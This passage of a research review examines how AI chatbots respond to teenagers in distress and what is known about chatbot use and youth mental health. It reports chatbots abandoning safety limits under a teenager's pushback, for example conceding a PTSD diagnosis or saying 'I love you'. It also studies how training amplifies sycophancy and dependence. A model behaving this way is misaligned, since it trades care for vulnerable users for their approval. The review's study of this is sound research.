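| Relationship with the user | 51.8% | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

In the 43.3% figure, a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any variant of that scenario, and a scenario has about nine variants on average. The figure therefore measures whether a chatbot can fail in a given situation, not the share of conversations that went wrong. This strict count is defensible because a chatbot should also be safe with teenagers who don't cooperate. The comparisons between branches give lower figures. Without the extra instructions, chatbots failed 19.9% of the time when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* also reports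 that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios, though on a different set of risks.

The chatbots' failure rates ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash without the extra instructions, and from 7.5% to 43.6% with them. Since some models fail four times as often as others on the same scenarios, much of the problem is evidently avoidable with current technology.

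### What telling the model about its user changed

The extra instructions stated that the user was between 13 and 17. They also told the model to avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, encourage the user to seek support from trusted people, refuse harmful requests, and direct a teenager in immediate danger to emergency help. Mock and colleagues adapted the instructions from OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. Because the instructions combined the user's age with these rules, the test can't separate the effect of stating the age from the effect of the rules.

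Failures fell for all 18 chatbots, mostly on behaviour named in the instructions. Failures on emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%, and on help with substance misuse from 56% to 22%. Even on these behaviours, many replies only moved from a fail to a partial pass. On emotional dependence, for example, full passes rose from about 4% to 18%.

The instructions barely reduced failures in the most dangerous cases. When a teenager showed signs of suicide risk without mentioning suicide, the failure rate stayed at 52%. After recent self-harm, when the chatbot should ask about injury and suicidal intent, the rate stayed close to 75%. A rule about teenagers in danger only helps if the model recognises the danger, while a rule against romantic role-play is fairly easy to follow because the user has to ask for the role-play.

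Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning text they generate before a reply, and Mock and colleagues checked this text for details that clinicians had marked as warning signs. At the start of a conversation, the text left out such a detail only 1% of the time. In 30% of cases, it mentioned the detail without connecting it to any risk. This casts doubt on Common Sense Media's explanation that chatbots process messages somewhat independently. A model normally receives the whole conversation with every new message, and in these cases it had the relevant facts but did not treat them as a reason to act.

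Replies often failed even when the reasoning text identified the risk. If the text identified the risk but did not plan every step that the criterion required, 58% of replies failed, compared with 66% when it did not identify the risk and 14% when it included a complete plan. The cases with complete plans may have been easier, which would explain some of the difference, and saved text can omit part of what led to a reply. Still, a developer could try training models to plan the required steps, which is a more specific target than making them safer with teenagers.

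### When the teenager pushes back

In the branches, chatbots often abandoned a limit when the teenager objected to it. Without the extra instructions, pushback raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 on mental health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice. More than 80% of the chatbots got worse on these criteria. With the instructions, the increases were 4.0, 9.9 and 7.7 points. The teenager's response to a refusal or an offer of help made more difference than how much they disclosed.

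In one conversation, a simulated 16-year-old with nightmares about past abuse asks Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether they have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Claude answers that it cannot diagnose anyone, but the teenager complains of being sent away and keeps asking, and in its seventh reply Claude writes that PTSD is likely. In another conversation, a 14-year-old who has talked to the chatbot every night for ten months asks GPT-5.6 Luna to say "I love you". It declines several times, offers a version that it labels as pretend, and finally writes only those three words.

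This looks like sycophancy, since the facts had hardly changed but the user had become more displeased. It also helps to explain why chatbots did worse in long conversations in Common Sense Media's assessment, because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to object. A chatbot may get worse over 20 exchanges more because of what the teenager does in them than because of their number.

When the teenager turned down outside help, failures rose most on emotional dependence, by 17.6 points without the instructions and 1.6 points with them. When chatbots skipped a required step, the reason they usually gave in their saved reasoning was that the teenager had already refused it. A school counsellor might make the same choice to keep a frightened child talking, so whether some of these replies count as failures depends on what one thinks a good reply is.

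### What child safety experts count as a good reply

Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each looked at two or three messages from an imagined child, with two real chatbot replies to each message. Most of the researchers were at Microsoft, which sells its own chatbot, but they quote the practitioners at length, and many of the comments are severe.

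Many tests count a refusal as safe because it contains nothing harmful. The practitioners thought a bare refusal could do damage. When a child who already believes that nobody will help finally asks, they may take "I can't help with that" as proof. One practitioner called it irresponsible to leave a child with no follow-up and no one else to turn to.

The practitioners wanted the chatbot to notice the danger behind the question. When a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, one chatbot supplied them, and the practitioners were alarmed that it had ignored the ages. They preferred a reply that pointed out the problem in words a child would understand. They also wanted chatbots to ask about the child's situation before giving advice. Telling a child to talk to their parents is usually sensible, but it may put the child at risk if there is no food in the house because a parent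 is addicted to drugs. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* reports that two chatbots likewise answered questions about eating and weight with lists of advice, without asking for context.

They also cared about presentation. Younger children may stop reading after the first paragraph, so the most important step should come first. The name of a sexual assault hotline can put off a teenager who doesn't think of the relationship as assault. Above all, the chatbot should lead the child to a person who can help, while being honest that it is a machine.

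These wishes sometimes conflict. A chatbot can recommend a nearby clinic only if it knows where the child lives, and several practitioners did not want it to ask. Some wanted more specific advice, while others were wary of it. The practitioners saw only single replies, so they could not tell whether a chatbot that gave advice too early would have asked better questions later.

### How far experts disagree when they grade

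In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists each graded the same 360 chatbot replies about mental health, written in response to prompts that were not specific to teenagers. After training together for 90 minutes, they rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Their agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and a value under 0.40 counts as poor.

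The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they didn't remind the user that they came from an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy. When that psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view.

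In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and the strictest worried most about the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that more raters or better averaging would not remove such differences. As they also stress, disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous subjects, but the effect was modest. Scores for replies on suicidal thoughts deviated from the average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies on attention deficit disorder.

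Narrower questions seem to help graders agree. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.55 among the clinicians who checked SAFE-Teen's grading and 0.147 overall among the three psychiatrists. The comparison overstates SAFE-Teen's advantage, because much of its agreement was about whether a criterion applied at all. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the clinicians' majority in 91% of cases, but most of those were also criteria that did not apply. On the 58 judgements where both the model and the majority graded an actual reply, agreement was 0.66. That is high enough to compare chatbots with very different failure rates, but too low to separate two that differ by a few points. This limit would matter if a law made passing such a test a condition of release.

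### How small failure rates add up

Suppose that a chatbot responds badly in 1% of conversations about personal problems (an invented figure), and that a teenager has 100 such conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all 100 go well is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the teenager has about a 63% chance of getting at least one bad response.

Independence means that a failure in one conversation doesn't change the chance of a failure in the next. That is doubtful here. In SAFE-Teen, failures varied with the model, the topic and the teenager's reaction, and a real teenager will often use the same chatbot, return to the same problem and argue in the same way, so failures would cluster. In the extreme case, if 100 teenagers each had 100 conversations, one would get a bad response every time and the others would never get one, though the overall failure rate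 would still be 1%.

The truth probably lies between these cases, so the simple calculation probably overstates how many teenagers experience a failure and understates how often it happens to those who do. Either way, a million such conversations would be expected to contain about 10,000 bad ones. SAFE-Teen's failure rates shouldn't be used in this calculation, because its clinicians deliberately wrote difficult scenarios, while most teenagers' conversations with chatbots are about schoolwork or information.

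### From the test to a real teenager

The simulated teenagers are played by a language model. Clinicians rated GPT-5.6 Terra's messages in that role "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but Mock and colleagues did not ask any adolescents to rate them. The simulated 14-year-old who wants to hear "I love you" asks again and again, where a real one might give up or close the app. Twenty exchanges are also very few compared with the months of conversation in the court cases. Zuromski and colleagues found no evaluation that had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots, so nobody knows how closely the simulated ones resemble them.

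SAFE-Teen also tested its models through programming interfaces, the connections that software developers use, so it left out the safeguards a company builds around a model, such as filters, age checks and alerts to parents. A finished product could be considerably safer than its model, but this needs testing too. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and the Youth AI Safety Institute, a group within Common Sense Media, tested it with more than 4,000 prompts, some of them before the launch. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the product refused explicit sexual role-play. But the testers received no parental alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that some of these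 conversations lasted an hour. The accounts were new, so the test does not show whether the alert system would react to a longer history.

A bad reply may not cause harm, because a teenager may ignore it or tell a friend who gives better advice. Some failures are also less serious than others. Telling a 16-year-old that PTSD is likely, for example, might even prompt a visit to a doctor. Good replies may also fail to help. Zuromski and colleagues describe interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported using the crisis lines that the chatbots had recommended, and some found the referral distressing. No study has checked whether teenagers use the crisis lines that chatbots recommend.

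## Does chatbot use make young people's mental health worse?

Researchers have repeatedly found that teenagers who confide in chatbots tend to be lonelier and more distressed than those who don't. There is little evidence that chatbots caused the loneliness or distress, and the main study to follow minors over time suggests that the distress came first. Randomised trials are the best test of cause. Two recent trials found that everyday chatbot use had small or undetectable effects on average, but they recruited only adults.

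### Surveys of teenagers

Most studies of minors are cross-sectional, meaning researchers question each teenager once and check whether those who use chatbots more also feel worse. For *Multi-Domain Self-Esteem Profiles Associated with Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI*, Vorac, Schmidtova and colleagues (2026) surveyed 42,772 Czech pupils aged 13 to 17 at school, with a teacher supervising. They sorted the pupils into three groups by self-esteem, based on how valued the pupils felt at home, at school and among friends. Pupils in the group with the lowest self-esteem talked to AI as a friend and used it for emotional support more than the others, and were more likely to find it easier and safer to talk to than people. They also reported the most anxiety and depression over the previous two weeks. With so many pupils, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

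In a Danish survey, the number of students who seemed to use chatbots for company depended on how that use was defined. *Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Arthur Herbener and Malene Damholdt questioned 1,599 high-school students, of whom 234 said they had had a friend-like conversation with a chatbot in the past month. The researchers then read the students' own descriptions and found that most of these conversations were practical. Only 39 students (2.4%) had wanted company or emotional support. Those 39 were lonelier and felt less supported than students who used chatbots for practical purposes or not at all.

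Other studies also suggest that the purpose of use matters more than the amount. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on adolescents and uses studies of young adults to fill gaps. In one study of Chinese college students, depression was associated with using chatbots for companionship but not for learning. In another, young adults who used AI to learn and explore were less depressed, anxious and lonely than others. Surveys that measure only how often people use chatbots combine these groups, so the association they find depends on the share of each group in the sample.

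Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* and found that daily users of generative AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it, so the share of people affected rises by less than 30%. If 20% of the other adults were depressed (an invented figure), about 24.5% of daily users would be. The association was stronger among younger users, though all of them were adults. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* also reports more moderate or severe depression among chatbot users in a survey of 1,004 university students in China, most of them aged 18 to 20.

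### Why the chatbot may not be the cause

*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, another cross-sectional study, found that adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were both more anxious and more dependent on AI. A 14-year-old whose father constantly belittles her might be anxious because of him and confide in a chatbot because it never shouts at her. A survey would record an anxious girl who uses a chatbot a lot, even though the chatbot did not cause her anxiety. This is confounding, where a third factor causes both of the things researchers are comparing.

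The same girl may have turned to the chatbot because she was already too anxious to talk to her classmates, which would be reverse causation. Or the chatbot might really be making her anxiety worse, if she would otherwise have told an aunt who could help. She would give the same answers on a questionnaire in all of these cases.

Confounding can produce a large difference in anxiety between heavy chatbot users and other teenagers even if chatbots have no effect. Suppose, in an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 teenagers suffer abuse at home. Half of the 200 are anxious and half are heavy chatbot users, but the heavy users among them are no more likely to be anxious than the rest. Of the other 800, 10% are anxious and 10% are heavy users, again with no connection between the two. In total, 58 of the 180 heavy users are anxious (32%), compared with 122 of the other 820 teenagers (15%). Heavy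 users are more than twice as likely to be anxious, even though taking away their chatbots would not reduce their anxiety.

Researchers can partly account for home life by comparing teenagers with similar home lives, but only if they asked about it. Even then, they would not know whether chatbot use or poor mental health came first. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes this point about the studies linking conversational AI to loneliness, social anxiety, depression and low self-esteem. Those studies are consistent with unhappy people turning to chatbots to cope, but they can't establish that this is what happens.

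### Studies that follow people over time

In a 2024 study, Huang and colleagues questioned the same Chinese adolescents twice. Nagata and colleagues report that anxiety and depression predicted greater dependence on AI later, among teenagers who had started out equally dependent. In the reverse comparison, among teenagers whose mental health was similar at first, dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health later. Anxious and depressed teenagers more often used AI to escape their feelings or to find company, and these motives linked their distress to later dependence.

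This is the best evidence on minors so far, and it favours reverse causation. But it is a single study, its data predate most of the chatbots teenagers use now, and it measured dependence on AI rather than time spent with a companion chatbot. Nagata and colleagues suggest that the relationship may run in both directions, which is plausible, but the longitudinal study of adolescents they cite supports only one.

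Two studies not specifically about teenagers point more towards harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second. The researchers corrected for this by modelling who was likely to return, but this can fail if people left for reasons the model doesn't capture, which could include becoming too depressed to answer surveys or losing interest in chatbots.

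The second is a 12-month study of adults, described in PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. On one measure, people who increased their chatbot use later felt lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected led to more chatbot use, but more use did not lead to further disconnection. The researchers urged caution because they were looking for patterns rather than testing a particular prediction.

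In an American study, the psychologist Thao Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners and will follow them for 18 months, according to Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*. The researchers want to find out when digital interactions help or harm teenagers' relationships, mental health and school results. Participants will share data from their phones, so the researchers won't have to rely on what teenagers remember about their use. The study covers digital technology in general, not only chatbots.

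The university's headline is misleading, because this study has no results yet. The article is about a paper in which Ha and her co-authors, two of them high-school students, describe possible harms. Teenagers might talk to a chatbot instead of having a difficult but useful conversation with a friend, or they might come to expect the constant approval a chatbot gives from a boyfriend or girlfriend. Ha's study could test both ideas, but teenagers with a romantic partner are probably less isolated than average, so it may include few of the lonely teenagers who cause the most concern. With 300 adolescents, it is also far too small to measure an effect on suicide.

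In August 2026 Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people to see how chatbot use affects their risk of suicide, willingness to seek help or use of treatment. The court cases and simulated conversations therefore can't be checked against data on what usually happens to suicidal teenagers who use chatbots.

### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to groups by chance. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so confounding and reverse causation can't systematically produce a difference at the end. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 981 adults, whose average age was 40. Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI. The participants agreed to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

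The researchers assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They discussed personal topics, such as what they felt grateful for, impersonal topics, such as the history of technology, or anything they liked. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Because every group used ChatGPT, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused these changes.

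Fang and colleagues compared the assigned conditions and also looked at how long participants talked each day, which participants chose themselves. The table gives the main regression coefficients, which estimate differences in final scores after adjusting for starting scores. A positive coefficient means more loneliness, dependence or problematic use.

| Comparison | Assigned or chosen | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
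|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Assigned | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Assigned | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Assigned | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | Chosen | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences in the first three rows are small, given that the loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4. Personal topics went with slightly more loneliness but less dependence, so the results don't fit the common assumption that a more human-like chatbot or more intimate topics must be worse for people.

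In the last row, people who talked for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. This doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, because they chose how long to talk. The researchers allowed for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation but not the effect of events during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both become lonelier and spend more evenings with ChatGPT. In one heading, Fang and colleagues call the link an "impact" of daily use, which goes further than the design allows.

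Even the comparisons between assigned groups are less reliable than they seem, because the figures for voice hold daily time constant when the voices themselves made people talk for longer. People averaged 5.56 or 6.16 minutes a day with the voices, compared with 4.35 with text. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore sets typical voice users against unusually keen text users. The advantage of the voices also faded among people who used them for longer.

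Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

### A trial of Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared chatbot use with a non-chatbot activity, which the ChatGPT trial did not do. The study assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots to prove they had done the task. The trial was completed by 155 people, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

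Replika made no detectable difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group reported more desire to connect with others after one week and after two, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had gone by the end of the study. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish for contact with other people. It might equally be a bad sign, because participants rated statements such as "I want or need company right now", which people can agree with because they feel lonely.

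People who saw Replika as more human-like thought it had done more for their relationships, but they scored no differently on a separate scale of social health. The link between seeing Replika as human-like and reporting a benefit was strongest at the end of the study. This is a good reason for caution about surveys in which users say a chatbot has helped them.

Four weeks after the trial, among those who answered a follow-up survey, 22% of the Replika group said they had continued to use it, compared with 62% of the games group. For a typical adult, Replika seems to be less habit-forming than the games. But the researchers paid these people to use Replika, and few of them may have wanted a companion. Someone who looks for one because they are lonely could react very differently.

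The trial was also too small to reliably detect a modest effect. By the standard formula, two groups of this size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread). The trial would probably have missed a difference half as large, which would matter if it applied to millions of users.

### Chatbots built to improve mental health

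Some companies and researchers have designed chatbots to support young people's mental health. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* (Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser, 2026) found only five studies of such apps with participants aged 11 to 24.

| App | Participants analysed | Comparison group | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside | 116, aged 10–18 | None | Distress, depression, anxiety, loneliness |
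| Douyin companion | 657, average age 20.6 | Waiting list | Depression, anxiety, mood |
| Moa | 75, average age 20.4 | The app without its chatbot | Procrastination, stress |
| Wayhaven | 50, average age 22.1 | None | Anxiety, depression, well-being |
| BrotherlyACT | 15, aged 15–24 | None | Ease of use |

Høgsdal and colleagues describe the results for depression, anxiety and distress as promising. For minors, the evidence comes mainly from a study of Alongside, a school app that combines fixed rules with Anthropic's model Claude. The study had no comparison group, so an improvement among users doesn't show that the app worked. Teenagers often look for help when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better a month later without any app.

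The Douyin and Moa studies were randomised trials, but their participants were about 20 years old on average. The Moa trial had the better comparison, because both groups received an app and only the chatbot differed, but it aimed to help students stop procrastinating. In the Douyin trial, the comparison group waited for help, and people who know they are waiting may feel worse than people who are getting any kind of help.

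The designers of the Douyin chatbot, which is part of a large Chinese video app, meant it mainly as an emotional companion, not as a clinical service. The Douyin trial, the largest in a review of mental health apps, therefore tested a companion chatbot. This suggests that lawmakers can't neatly separate helpful therapeutic chatbots from harmful companions, although the Douyin product did include crisis detection and referrals to crisis services.

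None of the five studies used a standard method to look for harm. They reported no bad outcomes for mental health, but Høgsdal and colleagues point out this may only mean that nobody looked for them. A study that measures average depression before and after could easily miss a participant who became much worse.

### Reported help and missing treatment

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3%, or about 30 people, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but suicidal thoughts often pass, and a user can't know whether theirs would have passed without the chatbot. The survey also reached only current Replika users, so it would have missed anyone who had quit because the chatbot made them feel worse.

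Teenagers report harm as well. Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 3,466 American adolescents by Hinduja and Patchin, in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This is surprisingly high, because in Pew's survey only 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support at all. Some respondents may have understood the question more broadly than the researchers intended. Reports of harm depend on users' own interpretation, as reports of help do, and need the same caution.

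The case that chatbots help depends heavily on what teenagers would do without them. McBain and colleagues cite figures showing that about 40% of American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services. For these teenagers the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all, so even mediocre advice could be an improvement. Ha and colleagues make a similar argument about teenagers who are disabled, gay or transgender, or live in rural areas, and who may have few people to ask.

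Still, the health system has already reached some of the young people who ask chatbots for advice. In RAND's survey of people aged 12 to 21, 27.7% of those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had also asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% overall. These figures imply that roughly 30% of the chatbot users had talked to a physician in that period. Some of the other 70% may have seen a counsellor or needed no treatment. Nobody has measured how many untreated teenagers a chatbot has helped, or how many put off treatment because the chatbot seemed to be enough.

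The evidence that human help works for suicidal teenagers is also limited. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the American crisis service Crisis Text Line, report that dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured form of psychotherapy, reduces suicidal thoughts in young people. For most other psychological treatments, the evidence is weak or insufficient. Text-based crisis services staffed by people reduce distress in the short term, but researchers have not established that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Expecting a chatbot to meet a standard of proof that most human services have not met would be unreasonable, although those services, unlike most chatbots, exist for people in crisis.

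### What an average near zero can hide

The Replika trial suggests that harm that is both severe and widespread is unlikely among adults who use a companion chatbot lightly for three weeks. If ten minutes a day made half of adult users lonelier by a full standard deviation, average loneliness would rise by half a standard deviation, and the trial would probably have detected it. The trial is much weaker evidence about teenagers, or about use that goes on for months.

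The average effect is also a poor measure of rare harm. If a chatbot made 2% of its users worse by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. If another 2% of users improved by the same amount, the average would not move at all. An average near zero could therefore mean that chatbots do nothing, or that they seriously harm a few people and help a few others.

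Guingrich and Graziano tested whether Replika affected vulnerable people more. They classified 31 of the 78 people in the Replika group as vulnerable, based on their mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. These people did not report a larger effect on their social lives than the other 47. But the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more, and it measured how much people thought Replika had affected their relationships, not whether their mental health had deteriorated.

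The adult studies give conflicting evidence on whether younger people are more vulnerable. Perlis and colleagues found a stronger link between AI use and depression among younger adults, while Fang and colleagues found that older participants became slightly more dependent on ChatGPT. Neither finding necessarily applies to a 14-year-old. Based on RAND's later survey, about 4 million Americans aged 12 to 17 have asked a chatbot for mental health advice. If doing so seriously harmed one in 1,000 of them, that would be 4,000 teenagers, but a trial of a few hundred people would probably include no such cases.

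## Which design features can make minors dependent on a chatbot?

Even if a chatbot's average effect is near zero, a few teenagers may be unable to stop using it, and its design may affect how many. Researchers usually look for loss of control and for damage to sleep, schoolwork or friendships. Long hours alone aren't enough to show dependence, since a 15-year-old who writes stories with a chatbot every evening may just have a hobby. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed parents and experts in developmental psychology real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. Parents tended to react to a single worrying message, while the experts judged dependence by how often a pattern recurred and how long it lasted. Few experiments run long enough to observe such a pattern. Most measure something that may lead to it, such as trust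 in the chatbot or time spent in one sitting.

### How training produces sycophancy

Developers who train a chatbot on human ratings use the raters' choices between pairs of answers to build a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's answers in the raters' place. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that in one set of such choices, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

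Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn this preference into a pattern in a model's replies. In their analysis, a reply's probability after training is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β reflects how strongly training favors high scores. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 73% of the time. Under the usual scoring formula, agreeing answers then score one point higher. The trained model agrees 54% of the time with β at 1 and 76% of the time with β at 2.

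The effect almost vanishes if the model was already nearly certain to correct the user. A question about a capital city is therefore probably safer than one about whether a friend behaved badly, where many answers are plausible. Shapira and colleagues also derived a penalty for agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. In theory, then, developers could train on human ratings without making sycophancy worse, though Goldman may still be right that it is inherent in today's chatbots.

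Companies may have little commercial reason to make chatbots less sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the posters that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment was not about teenagers, and wanting to use a chatbot again is much weaker than being unable to stop.

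### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of 3,075 American adults, including a three-week trial of repeated use with 1,364 of them. The researchers randomly assigned the trial participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. They asked those with a chatbot to hold 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

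People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their contact with other people than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think this narrower gap explains much of the lower satisfaction, because human company seems less special when people can get nearly the same understanding from a machine without effort.

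The difference in satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it may be larger than in ordinary use because the researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do damage. The trial compared two styles of chatbot, so it doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people less satisfied than using none. People with weaker social ties were no more affected than others, which is weak evidence against the idea that sycophancy mainly harms lonely people. But the trial included no minors, and a 13-year-old has far less experience of friendship to compare with the chatbot's approval.

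In another of the five studies, 500 adults tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If a setting let users choose a less flattering chatbot, most would therefore probably still use the flattering one.

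### Chatbots that talk like a friend

A chatbot can also encourage attachment by presenting itself as someone who cares. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested this with 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each participant read two short conversations, in random order, about a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In the relational version, the chatbot claimed to care and promised always to listen. In the transparent version, it said that AI has no feelings and talked about what helps students in general. The conversations were almost the same length and contained similar advice. Participants then said which chatbot they would prefer.

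Of 253 children, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Another 27 did not want to talk to either. Parents were more cautious about what their children should use, but 53.4% still chose the relational chatbot and 28.8% chose the transparent one.

The children rated the relational chatbot as more human-like, more trustworthy and emotionally closer. They also gave it a higher average rating for helpfulness than the transparent one (4.29 against 3.88 out of 5). This gap was wider than the one for trust (3.95 against 3.64), but unlike the trust gap it was not statistically significant, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both chatbots equally helpful. If a company adopted the transparent style, children might still find its chatbot less helpful.

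Children who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. Their relationships with other children were weaker than those of children who liked both. Depression did not differ significantly. On an anxiety scale where the average for American children is 50, the relational group scored 51.3, which is about average, and the roughly 35 children who preferred the transparent chatbot scored 44.9, which is below average. The finding gives some support to the worry about vulnerable children, but it doesn't mean that the relational style appeals only to a troubled minority.

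The children read someone else's conversation and never used either chatbot, so the experiment measured appeal, not dependence. The two versions also differed in several ways. The transparent chatbot avoided the word "I" and sounded somewhat like a leaflet, and some children may have disliked that style more than the reminder that it had no feelings.

### Memory and personalisation

A chatbot with memory can follow up on a teenager's exam the next day. This may make the teenager feel known, and it makes leaving harder because a new chatbot would have no record of them. The evidence comes mostly from users' own accounts. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed Reddit posts probably written by teenagers. Some users kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten, and others copied old conversations into a new account to continue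 with the same characters. When an update changed how one character talked, its user described it as dead. Another user said that a copy on a different service would not feel like the same companion, so the attachment seems to depend on the chatbot's manner as well as on the record of past chats.

Some of this can happen even when a chatbot doesn't remember past conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after every conversation, and people still felt increasingly understood over the three weeks. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that remembered everything might produce the same feeling without flattery, but they did not test this.

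Removing memory would also make a product less safe in one way. If dependence appears as a pattern over weeks, as the experts told Yu and colleagues, a product that keeps no record between conversations cannot detect it.

### Hooks and guilt when the user says goodbye

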